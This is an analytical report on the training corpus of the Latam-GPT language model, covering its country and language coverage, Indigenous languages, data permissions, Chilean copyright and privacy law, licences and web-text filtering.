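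A larger issue is that text from Latin America is not always about Latin America. A Mexican physicist's paper on optics comes from the region but may contain nothing specific to it, while a study of earthquake damage in Chilean towns is both from the region and about it. CENIA collected data largely by approaching institutions, which guarantees where a text comes from but not what it is about. Research institutes and universities produce a great deal of writing on science and medicine, so a substantial part of the partner data could be regional only in origin. Such text might help the model write like a Latin American academic, but it would do little to help it answer questions about local foods such as sopaipillas.

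### Countries

The model card names 20 places: Argentina, Bolivia, Brazil, Chile, Colombia, Costa Rica, Cuba, the Dominican Republic, Ecuador, El Salvador, Guatemala, Honduras, Mexico, Nicaragua, Panama, Paraguay, Peru, Puerto Rico, Uruguay and Venezuela. These are Brazil and all of Spanish-speaking Latin America, including the US territory of Puerto Rico.

Context reported in 2025 that Brazil and Mexico contributed most of the material. Slightly more than half of the people in the 20 places live in those two countries, so this is roughly what one would expect if the data followed population. The amount of text per person is a better measure of representation, particularly for small countries.

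Wikipedia, one of the sources Context mentions, gives a rough idea of how the corpus's coverage might vary by country. The Wikipedia articles behind the LatamQA test come to about 29 per million people in Brazil, 37 in Mexico and 16 in Honduras. Honduras has about half as many per person as the other two, but Brazil has more than thirty times as many as Honduras in total. The total matters more for a model, because a Honduran dish has to be mentioned about as often as a Brazilian one before the model learns it, however few Hondurans there are.

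If CENIA had divided the 297 billion tokens strictly by population, Honduras would have about 5 billion, or the equivalent of about 33,000 books. That would be plenty to teach a model a good deal about the country. The real figure could be much lower, because Honduras may have fewer digitized collections. In the 2025 ILIA index, Honduras scored 36.8 for data availability and governance, compared with 65.8 for Chile and 65.0 for Brazil.

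Partnerships were uneven too. AFP's report, CEPAL's case study and the science ministry's list of agreements together name partners in 11 of the 20 places, but none in Bolivia, Cuba, El Salvador, Guatemala, Honduras, Nicaragua, Paraguay, Puerto Rico or Venezuela. Some of these nine probably do have partners, since the latest total is 15 countries with partners. For several others, the corpus must rely on web pages and on what institutions elsewhere have written. Most of these places were already short of text.

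Context reported that libraries and universities in Spain supplied some of the texts, but Spain is not on the model card's list. The team may have dropped the material from Spain before training, or kept it without counting it as regional data. The difference matters because existing models already cover Spain better than Latin America.

### The missing Caribbean

The model card presents Latam-GPT as a model for "Latin America and the Caribbean", and its sample code instructs the model to act as an assistant with that focus. But from the Caribbean islands, the list includes only Cuba, the Dominican Republic and Puerto Rico. It omits Haiti, which has nearly 12 million people, about as many as the Dominican Republic. It also omits Jamaica, Trinidad and Tobago, Barbados and the other English-speaking islands, as well as Aruba and Curaçao. On the mainland, it leaves out Belize, Guyana and Dutch-speaking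 Suriname.

Haiti is a striking omission because its people have the problem that Latam-GPT is supposed to address. Brookings chose Haitian Creole as its example of global models failing in local contexts. ChatGPT had once used a made-up word to translate "asylum" into the language.

Language partly explains why Haiti and Suriname are missing, since the model supports only Spanish, Portuguese and English. It cannot explain the absence of Jamaica or Guyana, where English is the official language. A shortage of data is not a convincing reason for leaving out Jamaica either, because Jamaica scored 39.2 for data in the ILIA index, almost the same as Costa Rica (39.7), which is on the list.

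The most likely reason is that CENIA started the project with organizations it already knew, which were in Spanish-speaking countries. Some text about Jamaica or Haiti has probably entered the corpus anyway, for instance through Dominican writing about Haitian migration, but it would show these countries mainly as their neighbors see them. Most of Latam-GPT's information about them presumably still comes from Llama.

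## Which languages are included

Latam-GPT 1.0 supports Spanish, Portuguese and English. It can produce text in other languages, but the team warns in the model card that performance outside these three is limited and "not a primary objective of this version". Meta's Llama 3.1 already supported all three, so the regional data did not add a language. It could only change the kind of Spanish and Portuguese the model writes and the information it has about the places where people speak them.

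### Whether the corpus includes Indigenous languages

Published accounts disagree on whether Latam-GPT's training data includes Indigenous languages. In November 2025, Brookings wrote that it did, and discussed Quechua, Guaraní and Mapudungun, the language of the Mapuche people of Chile and Argentina. In February 2026, Euronews and the Buenos Aires Times described the content as mainly Spanish and Portuguese, with Indigenous languages planned for later.

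The best evidence is an interview in WIRED's *Latam-GPT: Meet the Open Source AI of Latin America* (2025), in which CENIA's director, Álvaro Soto, said that the first version focused on cultural information about ancestral peoples "rather than on the language itself" and that the languages would come in the future. The model card's list of three languages fits this. Even Latin America Reports, which called the preservation of Indigenous languages a central pillar of the model, described adding Mapudungun and Rapa Nui (the Polynesian language of Easter Island) as future work.

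Brookings also reported that the corpus includes over 1,500 languages. The regional material can't include that many, because Latin America has only several hundred Indigenous languages. The number may come from a general multilingual dataset, or from the Swiss model that the same article discusses.

CENIA almost certainly did not try to train version 1.0 in any Indigenous language. Some text in these languages has probably entered the corpus anyway, because anthropologists quote people in Quechua, and Paraguayan textbooks may include passages in Guaraní. There is probably too little of it to make much difference. The model could even be worse at these languages than Llama, because the extra training included so little text in them.

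The confusion may have started because one of the corpus's subject areas is "Indigenous peoples". A Spanish article about Mapuche weaving belongs under that heading even if it contains no Mapudungun. The material from Indigenous communities that Alexandra García described to The World, including oral histories on paper, may well be in Spanish too.

Text about Indigenous peoples can misrepresent them. Soto's two examples were the Aztecs and the Incas, whose empires fell in the sixteenth century, and a model could learn a lot about them without learning how Nahuatl and Quechua speakers live today. At a forum of Indigenous digital activists in Mexico, Verónica Aguilar complained that AI draws on older material that is "muy folclorizante", meaning that it reduces people to folklore (Global Voices, *Indigenous digital activists in Mexico assert their self-determination*, 2025). More text of this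 kind might improve a model's test scores on Indigenous history while making its portrayal of Indigenous people worse.

### How much is in Spanish, Portuguese and English

CENIA has not published a breakdown by language. The closest substitute is a count of documents by country that WIRED published in 2025, when the collection held 2,645,500 documents. Brazil supplied 685,000, or 26%, although it has about a third of the combined population of the 20 places in the corpus. If most of the Brazilian documents were in Portuguese, the language made up roughly a quarter of the collection.

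The share in the final corpus could be lower. LatamGPT's Hugging Face page includes a Spanish web dataset of perhaps 129 billion tokens. If the team used all of it, and a quarter of everything else was in Portuguese, the Portuguese share would be

0.26 × (297 − 129) / 297 ≈ 15%.

This is a rough estimate, since documents vary in length and Brazilian researchers often publish in English. But a low share would be a concern, because every model tested on LatamQA did worst on Brazil.

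It is even harder to tell how much English the corpus contains. Context listed English among the languages of an early 70-billion-token version. TeleSemana's October 2026 description of the training data mentioned only Spanish and Portuguese. The model card mentions English as a language of the supervised fine-tuning, which followed training on the corpus.

CENIA has not explained why it kept English, but there are good reasons to. Llama learned most of its abilities from English text, and long training without English would risk catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities when a model trains on new data. Example instructions for fine-tuning are much easier to find in English. *The #Somos600M Project* (Grandury, 2024) found only about 14,000 instructions that people had originally created in Spanish, compared with 227,000 in Catalan. Many of the model's likely users, such as universities,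 also work partly in English.

### Regional varieties

Spanish is an official language in 22 countries by Grandury's count, and its grammar and vocabulary vary among them. The best-known difference is *voseo*, the use of *vos* instead of *tú* for the informal singular "you". It is standard in Argentina and Uruguay and common in much of Central America. For the plural "you", most of Spain uses *vosotros* among friends, while Latin Americans use *ustedes* with everyone.

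| English | Spain | Mexico | Argentina | Chile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| you have (to one friend) | tú tienes | tú tienes | vos tenés | tú tienes (*tenís* in casual speech) |
| you have (to several friends) | vosotros tenéis | ustedes tienen | ustedes tienen | ustedes tienen |
| computer | ordenador | computadora | computadora | computador |
| city bus | autobús | camión | colectivo | micro |
| avocado | aguacate | aguacate | palta | palta |

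Some words also have different meanings in different countries. *Guagua* means "bus" in Cuba and "baby" in Chile, so a model has to account for a text's country of origin to interpret it correctly.

A model learns to predict the forms in its training data, so it doesn't learn these differences from text from Spain. Spanish newspapers use *vosotros tenéis* far more often than *vos tenés*, so adding more text from Spain makes a model more likely to address an Argentine with forms used in Spain. Brookings reported complaints from users that existing models default to phrases from Spain.

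Translations from English can miss both regional usage and local subject matter. The English "you" could be *tú*, *vos*, *usted*, *vosotros* or *ustedes*, and a translator writing for a wide audience will usually avoid *vos*. Even a perfect translation into Argentine Spanish keeps the subject matter of the original. Soto told WIRED that a model asked for a classroom example would probably bring up George Washington.

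Latam-GPT's own data may have had too much text from Spain. WIRED counted 325,000 documents from Spain, about one in six of those from Spanish-speaking countries and more than from Colombia (220,000) or Argentina (210,000). *LatamGPT Navigates the Gap Between Regional Aspiration and Market Realities* (Rivero, 2026) still included Spain in March 2026, though its figures appear to be WIRED's. It is unclear whether these documents stayed in the final corpus.

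The public may have supplied some everyday language. In February 2025 the project invited people to send in Spanish texts showing how people write in different countries, InfoQ reported. It is unclear how many did.

Portuguese is less of a problem. Brazil has about twenty times as many people as Portugal, so most of the Portuguese text Llama learned from was probably already Brazilian.

There is no official measure of how well Latam-GPT handles any of these varieties. LatamQA would not provide one, because a multiple-choice test cannot show whether a model uses *vos* correctly. The differences can also affect practical tasks such as hate-speech detection, and Grandury cites research on how well it carries over from one variety of Spanish to another.

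### Why Indigenous languages are harder

The main obstacle is a shortage of digital text. Quechua has more than 7 million speakers and its own edition of Wikipedia, which many smaller languages lack. For command of the language alone, the AI systems tested in the Inter-American Development Bank's *Resumen ejecutivo* averaged 7.58 out of 10 in Basque, 4.53 in Quechua, 2.68 in Guaraní and 0.42 in K'iche'.

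Basque is a useful comparison because it has under a million speakers and is unrelated to Spanish, so resemblance to a bigger language can't explain its score. But schools, newspapers and a regional government produce text in Basque. Although Guaraní has several million speakers and is an official language of Paraguay, most writing there is in Spanish.

Grammar makes the shortage worse. Duan, Fasola and colleagues (2019), in *A Resource for Computational Experiments on Mapudungun*, describe the language as polysynthetic, meaning that a single word can combine many meaningful parts. *Amulayan*, for example, means "I will not go":

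amu (go) + la (not) + ya (future) + n (I)

The parts of Mapudungun words combine in so many ways that a particular long word may appear only once or twice in a large collection of text. A model therefore has to learn the parts instead, but Llama's system for dividing text into tokens was not designed for Mapudungun and may split words in the wrong places.

Spelling divides the text further. Duan and colleagues write "Mapudungun", while Ahumada (2022), in a thesis at the University of Chile, writes "Mapuzugun". Ahumada built a program that detects which of several writing systems a text uses and another that splits words into their parts. If 300 occurrences of a word are spread evenly over three spellings, each spelling appears only 100 times, and a model has to learn that all three are the same word. Converting everything to one system would solve this but would mean choosing one group's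 spelling over another's.

Much of what speakers know has never been written down. Someone has to record and transcribe an oral tradition before a text model can use it. Duan and colleagues provide 142 hours of Mapudungun conversation with transcriptions and Spanish translations. At an assumed 150 words a minute, that is about 1.3 million words, or roughly a dozen novels. The conversations are all about medical treatment, so a model trained on them would learn more about illness than about farming or festivals. Speakers also switch between Mapudungun and Spanish, so a program that sorts text by language could easily misclassify the transcripts.

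### Who decides how a language is used

Even when enough text exists, it may be unclear who can agree to its use. A publisher that holds the rights to a book of Mapuche stories can usually license it without consulting the community the stories came from. AIthropology Lab's *Una lengua no es un evento* (2026) draws on the work of Yásnaya Elena Aguilar Gil, a Mixe linguist from Mexico, and on Indigenous digital activism there. The essay defends a collective right to decide whether a language should be included in an AI model, and on what conditions.

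CENIA has promised to publish the Latam-GPT corpus, and a community cannot withdraw its texts once other people have downloaded them. The community therefore has to decide whether to share its texts before they are collected, and it needs to know whether it is agreeing to their use in one translation tool or to unlimited reuse.

Leaving a language out also disadvantages its speakers, who then have to use AI tools in Spanish or Portuguese. Artdaily's *Conference explores the digital survival of Indigenous languages* (2026) reported on a lecture by the researcher Manuel Mager about the shortage of data and the ethics of using it. These two concerns don't have to conflict, since activists are asking for the power to decide and some communities want these tools.

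### CENIA's translators for Rapa Nui and Mapudungun

Jackeline Rapu, president of the Rapa Nui Language Academy, has said the Rapa Nui language is in crisis and has welcomed a translation tool that CENIA developed with the community.

According to its grant records, the Internet Society Foundation gave CENIA $200,000 for this work, a project running from May 2023 to May 2024 to extend the largest open-source translation engine to 204 languages. The engine was probably Meta's NLLB-200, which covers about 200 languages. The rest would be the grant's four target languages, Rapa Nui and three varieties of Mapudungun.

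CENIA worked with anthropologists from Chile's Catholic University, who showed the translators to native speakers and learners and collected their comments. It also released the code under an open licence, according to Internet Society's *From Easter Island to South America*. That account comes from the project's funder and has no accuracy figures, so it's hard to judge how good the translations are.

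In Lewis & Clark College's *Scholar Helps Build a ChatGPT for Latin America*, Vilches, a scholar working with CENIA, described a plan for each community to take ownership of its project and design its own learning tools. It is unclear whether this ownership includes legal control over the texts.

The translators are separate from Latam-GPT. If the communities agree, CENIA could use the same material to train a later version, but a collection of translated sentences would be tiny compared with 297 billion tokens. Smaller models for a single language may be more practical. The Inter-American Development Bank's innovation lab is involved in one such effort, GuaranIA, which aims to develop models in Guaraní, according to the bank's full report.

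### #Somos600M and community-built Spanish data

Volunteers were building Spanish-language resources before Latam-GPT's release. In 2024 SomosNLP, an online community of Spanish speakers led by María Grandury, ran #Somos600M, a project to create an open set of example instructions for fine-tuning and a public leaderboard for comparing models. The name refers to the world's 600 million Spanish speakers, including learners.

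At a hackathon in March and April 2024, participants produced 18 projects with 2,333,052 examples on subjects such as Peru's constitution, Colombian aviation rules, traditional recipes and Guaraní culture. The task was to generate synthetic data, so models wrote much of the text and people reviewed some of it. The set was only 324 megabytes, or about 139 bytes per example, which suggests that most examples were a line or two long. So little text would be negligible for pretraining, but fine-tuning needs far less.

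The community gathered 22 test sets for the leaderboard, including some translated from English that volunteers had begun to check. The 61 volunteers checked 60% of one well-known test but only 15% of each of two others, and about a tenth of the participants did most of the work. The leaderboard's first version covered Spanish, Catalan and Basque, but no Indigenous language of Latin America.

The leaderboard appears to have continued as La Leaderboard, which Grandury, Aula-Blasco and colleagues (2025) present as a ranking for Spanish varieties and the languages of Spain and Latin America. The team includes researchers from universities in Mexico, Argentina and Uruguay.

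Spanish-language models are now much more common. More than 19,000 open models are labeled as Spanish, according to the Instituto Cervantes' *Más de 19.000 modelos abiertos de inteligencia artificial están etiquetados en español* (2026). Spanish is the fourth most common language among open models, according to Euronews' *La IA en español despega con más de 19.000 modelos abiertos* (2026). The label alone doesn't show which country's Spanish a model writes.

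By July 2026, Grandury was a member of the Latam-GPT project's Hugging Face group, but it is unclear whether the team used any of the hackathon's examples to fine-tune the model.

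## How the data was obtained and licensed

CENIA obtained much of Latam-GPT's training text by asking institutions for it. In August 2025, CENIA's Alexandra García told The World that the project had explicit permission to use all of its data. "We wanted a model where you know where the data comes from," García said, adding that most commercial systems lacked that transparency.

Having permission for all its training text would set Latam-GPT apart from most large models, whose developers copy much of their text from the web without asking. The claim of full permission is plausible for text from partner institutions but hard to believe for the whole corpus. Even when a partner institution has given permission, the people who wrote the text may not have.

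### From a university archive to the corpus

An agreement would be the first step in adding material from a Chilean university's digital archive, such as a thesis, to the corpus. CRUCH, the council of rectors of Chile's universities, signed one with CENIA at a meeting in the Biobío region, apparently in late 2024. CENIA's director, Álvaro Soto, said there that universities generate "the knowledge and data that will feed the model". Emilio Rodríguez, the council's executive vice president, saw access to advanced tools, including Latam-GPT, as the benefit to universities.

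The council's announcement gives no terms for the data. The council of rectors doesn't own its members' archives, so each university presumably had to decide what to send.

No text of this or any other data agreement appears to be public, so there are no actual terms to quote. At a minimum, an agreement would need to settle:

- which documents CENIA receives
- whether CENIA may train models on them, including later versions and models for commercial use
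- whether CENIA may publish the documents in an open corpus
- who is liable if the institution did not hold the rights
- what happens to personal information in the documents
- whether the institution can withdraw them later

Publication is probably the hardest of these, because CENIA has promised to put the corpus online for anyone to download. A university could let CENIA train a model on its theses but refuse to let it give away copies of them.

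It is unclear how the files reached CENIA after the agreement, but a record of where each one came from would matter more, because it would let CENIA remove the thesis from later versions if the university or the thesis's author objected. The team wrote in the model card, which StudioRose95 has copied on Hugging Face, that it considered "traceability" when building the data. This suggests that it kept such records, at least for partner text.

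The project had four working groups, covering data, pretraining, alignment and evaluation, and ethics. It is unclear whether the ethics group examined individual collections, could reject one, or mainly wrote general rules. CENIA planned a joint paper on data governance, which would be a good place to explain the group's role.

Some institutions may have contributed text before signing an agreement. If any of the 30 partners still negotiating in early 2026 had already sent text, CENIA would have needed another form of permission to use it.

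### Whether all the data came with permission

García's own 2025 figures suggest that about a third of the corpus came from the web or other sources, not from partners.

Some of that text may have come from *red_pajama_es_hq*, the Spanish dataset on the project's Hugging Face page. Its name refers to RedPajama, an open imitation of the data Meta used for the first LLaMA. RedPajama's second version consists of Common Crawl web pages in five languages, including Spanish. Latam-GPT's page for the dataset also links to a paper on FineWeb, another large collection of filtered web pages, and lists no licence.

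Common Crawl copies web pages without asking their owners. Owners can block its crawler, but not blocking it is not explicit permission. CENIA could hardly have asked the owners itself, because the dataset has 129 million rows. Even at 100 rows per website, it would have had to contact the owners of about 1.3 million websites.

CENIA may have used this dataset only to develop its filters. But García's 2025 total of 4.5 trillion tokens included web data of some kind, and the same difficulty applies to any large collection of web pages.

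García's statement could still be accurate if it referred only to partner data, which was the subject of the interview, or if the team added web text after August 2025. García may also have counted public licences as permission. Wikipedia's licence, for instance, lets anyone reuse its articles if they give credit and share adaptations on the same terms, so CENIA did not need to ask for permission.

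My best guess is that García meant partner data. "Permissioned data", meaning text whose holder has agreed to its use for training, fairly describes that part, but applying the term to all of LatamGPT Corpus 1.0 would require better evidence.

### When the institution is not the author

An institution can own a copy of a text without owning the rights to it. Copyright in Chile lasts for 70 years after the author's death, so until 2043 only the rights holder can license Pablo Neruda's poems for training, even if a library has every book he wrote.

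The problem differs between types of institution. The details depend on national law and individual contracts, but the usual position is roughly this:

| Institution | What it can usually permit | Whose permission may be missing |
|---|---|---|
| University | Use of its own reports and teaching materials | Authors of theses, academic publishers |
| Library | Use of scans of works whose copyright has expired | Living authors, heirs, publishers |
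| Newspaper | Use of articles by its staff | Freelancers, news agencies, letter writers |
| Ministry or parliament | Use of official documents | Outside consultants, members of the public who made submissions |
| Court | Use of its decisions | People whom the decisions describe |

The former student who wrote the thesis on earthquakes probably still holds the copyright. Students often sign a form that allows the university to store and display their work. A form from 2012 is unlikely to mention language models, and it is doubtful that permission to display a thesis covers training on it or giving it to another organization. The university could contact its former students, which would be slow, or send only theses with a suitable public licence. It is unclear what CENIA's partners did.

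Many academic texts have Creative Commons licences that forbid commercial use, but Latam-GPT's model card lists commercial use among the model's purposes. Lawyers disagree about whether such a licence restricts a model trained on the text, so a cautious team would leave these texts out.

Collecting text through institutions also favors people who already have institutions to represent them. Ulises Mejías, a researcher at the State University of New York, told The World that even regional projects could unintentionally erase communities with little presence in the media or academia. These communities have fewer archives to offer, and often less say over what others have written about them. (For Indigenous communities, this adds to the question of collective control over their languages.)

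### Copyright and text mining in Chile

Copyright gives authors control over the copying of their work, and training a model involves copying it several times. A developer downloads a text, stores a cleaned version and loads it into the memory of the training machines. Each copy needs the rights holder's permission or a legal exception.

When CENIA was assembling its corpus, Chile's copyright law had exceptions for purposes such as quotation and library use, but none written for text and data mining, the use of computers to find patterns in large collections. Some countries have such exceptions, which generally let people copy works they can already access lawfully in order to analyse them. The European Union adopted them in 2019 and lets rights holders opt out unless the mining is for scientific research.

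CENIA needed either permission to use works still under copyright or an argument that an existing exception applied. U.S. law may also matter because some of the project's servers were in the United States. Courts there would apply fair use, a more flexible test, to copies on those servers.

Chilean politicians had discussed a mining exception alongside the country's AI bill. In 2026 the government tried to pass one through a broader economic package, the National Reconstruction bill. Article 8 proposed changing the intellectual property law to allow training on protected works (Espinoza, 2026, *¿Es la IA una amenaza para la autoría artística?*). By July the article was one of the remaining obstacles to the package. Finance minister Jorge Quiroz promised a "third version" of it, but members of the Senate's finance committee seriously doubted that it belonged in the package, according to El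 Mostrador's *La tercera vida de artículo sobre IA* (2026). It is unclear whether any version became law.

CENIA's executive director, Rodrigo Durán, defended a broad exception that same month. He argued in *Un esquema que ofrezca certeza jurídica al minimizar el riesgo de judicialización* that the main economic benefit was legal certainty, because companies would be more willing to train models in Chile if they faced less risk of lawsuits. The sums at stake are large, with worldwide investment in computing infrastructure passing $320 billion in 2025, more than Chile's GDP.

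Durán also argued on cultural grounds that models without Chilean data perform worse and make up more when they deal with Chile. Developers increasingly train models on synthetic data, and models that have little information about Chile are unlikely to generate good text about it. Durán therefore expects Chilean identity to disappear from AI in the long run.

In the column, Durán called the concerns of the media and creative industries legitimate and accepted that the exception could in practice end their chance of selling texts for training. But Durán also compared these industries to the logician Kurt Gödel, who starved to death because he feared being poisoned.

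Cultural representation is a good reason to include Chilean text in training data, but it doesn't follow that the text should be free. Developers could pay for it, or ask for it as CENIA did. The best objection is that asking is slow and leaves out everyone who never answers. CENIA needed years to reach 41 agreements, and its partners still supplied less text than it used for training.

A copyright exception for text and data mining could also weaken Latam-GPT's position. It would let OpenAI or Google train on Chilean newspapers without paying, just as it would let CENIA do so. CENIA would keep an advantage only in material outside the public web, because such an exception normally requires lawful access and does not require archives to grant it.

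The wider AI bill, first filed in 2023, has also changed direction. Corvalán (2026) reported in *Las advertencias que asoman con el giro del gobierno* that in September 2026 the science ministry was preparing to replace the bill's preventive, European-style approach with a more flexible one. The bill has since advanced in the Senate, with the stated aim of regulating each technology in proportion to its context and actual impact, according to CNN Chile's *Avanza en el Senado proyecto de ley que regula los sistemas*. It is unclear whether the bill will address training data.

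### Personal data in court decisions

Durán also argued that text mining poses no new privacy risk, because the person doing it already has legitimate access to the text. Court decisions are a good test of this argument. Brookings reported that Latam-GPT's material includes decisions from Buenos Aires. Courts usually publish their decisions so the public can see how judges apply the law.

A court ruling about a dismissal might contain the worker's name, salary and medical history. Copyright is unlikely to stop CENIA from copying the ruling, and the court may be willing to supply it. But the worker never agreed to have this information used to train a language model, and the court cannot agree on the worker's behalf.

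The risk depends on what CENIA does with the ruling. A model is unlikely to memorize details that appear only once among 297 billion tokens, though repeated copies of the ruling would make this more likely. Publishing the corpus is probably riskier than publishing the model, since anyone who downloaded the corpus could search it for the worker's name. Replacing names with initials would help, but a small town, an unusual job and an illness can be enough to identify someone.

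If the worker then asked CENIA to delete the ruling, CENIA could remove it from its own copy of the corpus but not from copies that other people had downloaded. Removing its influence from the model would be harder, because no single parameter contains the ruling, and the reliable method is to retrain without it. Lawful access to a document therefore does not remove the privacy problem, and Durán's argument fails for texts like this ruling.

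Chile has passed a stricter data protection law, Law 21.719, but delayed its start. The law was due to take effect on 1 December 2026, and a new agency to enforce it should have been running by 1 June. Marusic (2026) reported in *La difícil implementación de la ley de protección de datos personales* that by August the agency did not exist and associations of large companies were asking for more time.

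In October, a Senate committee unanimously backed a delay. That version of the bill would have moved the law's start to December 2027 and left its main obligations unchanged, according to Senado de Chile's *Protección de datos personales* (2026). In November, Congress settled on 15 October 2027, according to 24 Horas' *La ley se posterga, pero los riesgos siguen*.

The bill was ready to become law on 19 November and provides for the early appointment of the agency's council, according to El Mostrador's *Cámara aprueba postergar Ley de Protección de Datos Personales* (2026). The government hopes the agency will issue its criteria before the new start date. The president presumably signed the delay before 1 December, when the law would otherwise have taken effect.

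Until October 2027, CENIA operates under a 1999 law that no dedicated agency enforces. Storing personal data counts as processing it, so the new law would apply to a corpus that CENIA still held or hosted in late 2027, even though the team collected the text years earlier. CENIA might be able to rely on the new law's allowance for research in the public interest.

As well as Chilean law, the data protection laws of Argentina, Brazil, Mexico and several other places on the model card's list of twenty are relevant. A single set of rules for the whole corpus would have to satisfy the strictest of them.

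### Licences for the model, corpus and tests

The model, the corpus and the question sets used to test it each need their own licence. Only the model's is clear. Because Latam-GPT is a modified version of Llama, the Llama 3.1 Community License applies to it. The licence allows people to use, change and redistribute the model without charge, including for commercial purposes. Its main conditions are:

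- Anyone who redistributes the model must include the licence and display the words "Built with Llama".
- A model built on Llama must have "Llama" at the start of its name. This explains the awkward official title, Llama-3.1-70B-LatamGPT-SFT-1.0.
- Users must follow Meta's acceptable use policy, which rules out purposes such as weapons development.
- Companies that had more than 700 million monthly users when Meta released Llama 3.1 need separate permission from Meta.
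- Users lose the licence if they break its terms, or if they sue over a claim that Llama infringes their intellectual property.

The last condition could affect some of CENIA's partners. A publisher that used Latam-GPT and then sued Meta for training Llama on its books would lose the right to use Latam-GPT.

CENIA can't waive any of these conditions. Whatever it eventually agrees with Microsoft about reuse of the model, Meta's terms will still apply.

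The corpus has no known licence, because CENIA has not released it. When it does, it can pass on only the rights it received. If some partners allowed training but not publication, CENIA will have to leave their text out or release the corpus in parts with different terms. This may be one reason for the delay, though CENIA has not explained it.

The Latam-GPT team made the CHOCLO and Trueque test questions, but the terms for others to use them are unclear. LatamQA, a test by Karmim and colleagues, draws on Wikipedia articles, so Wikipedia's requirements on credit and sharing may apply to its questions too. A licence for any of these tests would give no rights over the model or its training text.

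### Why "open source" is disputed

When Latam-GPT launched, AFP called it "open-source", but its Hugging Face page uses only "open". "Open source" is the wrong term mainly because the model is built on Llama.

The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the most widely used definition of open source, requires that anyone be able to use the software for any purpose. Meta's licence for Llama excludes some companies and some purposes, so it does not qualify. For AI systems, the organization also requires enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. CENIA has not yet published this information. Even if CENIA disclosed all of its own training data, the roughly 15 trillion tokens used to train Llama would remain undisclosed.

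Meta's licence lets a ministry run the model on its own servers and adapt it to its own documents. The licence's limit of 700 million users is larger than the population of Latin America and the Caribbean, so it is unlikely to affect any public body there. Many users will not care about the missing data, but it matters more to researchers who want to check what the model learned from and to authors who want to know whether CENIA used their work.

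### What CENIA has published

García wanted a model "where you know where the data comes from", which implied a full list of sources. The promised data catalogue and technical report would together give more detail on sources, selection criteria, training stages, evaluation methods and limitations.

| Item | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Model weights | Published on 1 June 2026 |
| List of subjects and countries | Published in the model card, without amounts |
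| LatamGPT Corpus 1.0 | No sign of publication |
| Data catalogue | No sign of publication |
| Technical report | No sign of publication |
| Data agreements with institutions | No public text known |

Six months is not a very long wait for a technical report, but the missing catalogue is harder to excuse. CENIA may lack the right to publish many of the texts. Unless its agreements require secrecy, though, it could still name each institution that supplied them and list how many documents and tokens each provided.

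### How Spain's ALIA-40b documents its data

Hugging Face's *ALIA-40b Model Card* is an example of such a dataset list. It names about 70 datasets, with the languages in each and usually a link or reference. The Barcelona Supercomputing Center trained ALIA-40b from scratch on 9.37 trillion tokens in 35 European languages, plus computer code.

The card also lists the largest sources. Colossal OSCAR, a collection of web pages, supplied 53.05% of the tokens, Starcoder (code) 13.67% and FineWeb-Edu (educational web pages) 10.24%. These figures give a reasonable idea of the mixture, but they are a little confusing because the team also writes that it replaced Colossal OSCAR with FineWeb-Edu partway through training.

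The entry for legal text is a useful comparison with Latam-GPT. It covers Spain's official gazettes, both houses of its parliament and Spanish court orders. The card puts its share between about 1.4% and 1.7% of a 2.68-trillion-token mixture, which works out at

0.014 × 2.68 × 10¹² ≈ 38 billion tokens

at the lower end and about 46 billion at the upper end. For Latam-GPT, nobody outside the project can tell whether court decisions make up 1% of the corpus or 20%.

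ALIA's list includes some sources with Latin American links, such as SciELO, a network of open-access journals that began in Brazil, and BrWaC, a collection of Brazilian web pages. However, the team may have used only SciELO's Spanish journals.

The Barcelona team released the model under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence with no limit on the number of users, and published its training scripts. The team could do this because it did not start from Llama. It also left out some texts for licensing reasons, including Basque web pages that barred commercial use.

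Its documentation has gaps. Readers have to e-mail for the summary of each dataset's licence, and the card describes several Spanish collections only as "internally generated" from a list of sources. At least two thirds of the listed mixture came from general web collections, whose makers did not ask each website for permission, so even good documentation would not mean that the writers had agreed. The Barcelona team could probably rely on the EU's copyright exceptions for text and data mining, but CENIA had no equivalent in Chile.

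CENIA may therefore have permission for a larger share of its text than the Barcelona team has for ALIA's. But outsiders can check ALIA's sources, while they have to rely on CENIA's own description of Latam-GPT's.

### Payment and Access Now's criticism

Permission and documentation leave open what the people who supplied the text should get in return. Access Now, an international digital rights organization, has addressed this question in its work on AI in Latin America. Giandana Gigena (2026) wrote in *Gobernanza de datos en la era de la inteligencia artificial* that developers collect data from the web without compensating the communities that look after it.

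This criticism applies to AI development in general, but it applies differently to the two parts of Latam-GPT's corpus. Partner institutions at least had a chance to refuse or bargain, while anyone who wrote a web page in the corpus had no such chance, just like the people whose pages Meta used for Llama.

Access Now does not oppose regional or open models. *La receta para una inteligencia artificial con sabor latinoamericano* (Giandana Gigena, 2026) treats the launch of Latam-GPT as an occasion to consider which steps the region should prioritize. In October, *Openness in AI development* (Giandana Gigena, 2026) argued that openness can give people more agency over AI. Publishing the corpus would serve that aim, but it would also let commercial developers take the same text for free, a practice the November article criticizes.

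It is unclear whether CENIA has replied to Access Now. Durán came closest to answering in a column published four months before the November article, arguing that creators may lose income but that everyone in Chile gains from models with better knowledge of the country. Sebastián Lehuedé, a Chilean researcher at King's College London, was less sure that the benefits would spread evenly. Lehuedé told The World that Latin America already supplies minerals, energy and labor to the AI industry, and that the question now is how the groups that provide them can benefit.

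There is no public evidence that CENIA paid its partners for text. Rodríguez told the rectors that they could use the model in return, but anyone can now download it, whether or not they contributed.

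## How the text was filtered, supplemented and mixed

CENIA has not published the full process that turned its raw text into training data, but the project's GitHub page lists public tools that identify a document's language, label toxic text and remove personal details. The last of these could have removed the names from court rulings, if the team ran it before training. Omar Florez's slides are the main source for the later steps, from mixing the text to training on it.

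### How a classifier chose web pages

The best-documented filter produced *RedPajama's High Quality Spanish subset*, the web dataset listed on the project's Hugging Face page as *red_pajama_es_hq*. Its text comes from 84 snapshots of Common Crawl. The team used Llama 3.1 70B to grade the educational quality of 550,000 documents. Grading everything this way would have taken far too much computing power, so the team trained a much smaller model to predict the grades on a scale from 0 to 5, and ran it on the whole Spanish collection. The 129 million documents in the dataset all scored at least 2.5.

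The method comes from *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024), which applied it to English web pages. Llama 3 70B graded 460,000 pages and was told to look for grade-school and middle-school knowledge, so that it would not favor very technical pages. *The FineWeb Datasets* rounded the scores to whole numbers and kept pages with a 3 or higher, which reduced 15 trillion tokens to 1.3 trillion. Latam-GPT's cutoff of 2.5 is nearly identical, because scores just above 2.5 round to 3.

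The filter worked well by the FineWeb team's measures. A small model trained on the educational pages scored 37% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects, compared with 33% for one trained on the unfiltered pages. On ARC, a set of school science questions, the score rose from 46% to 57%.

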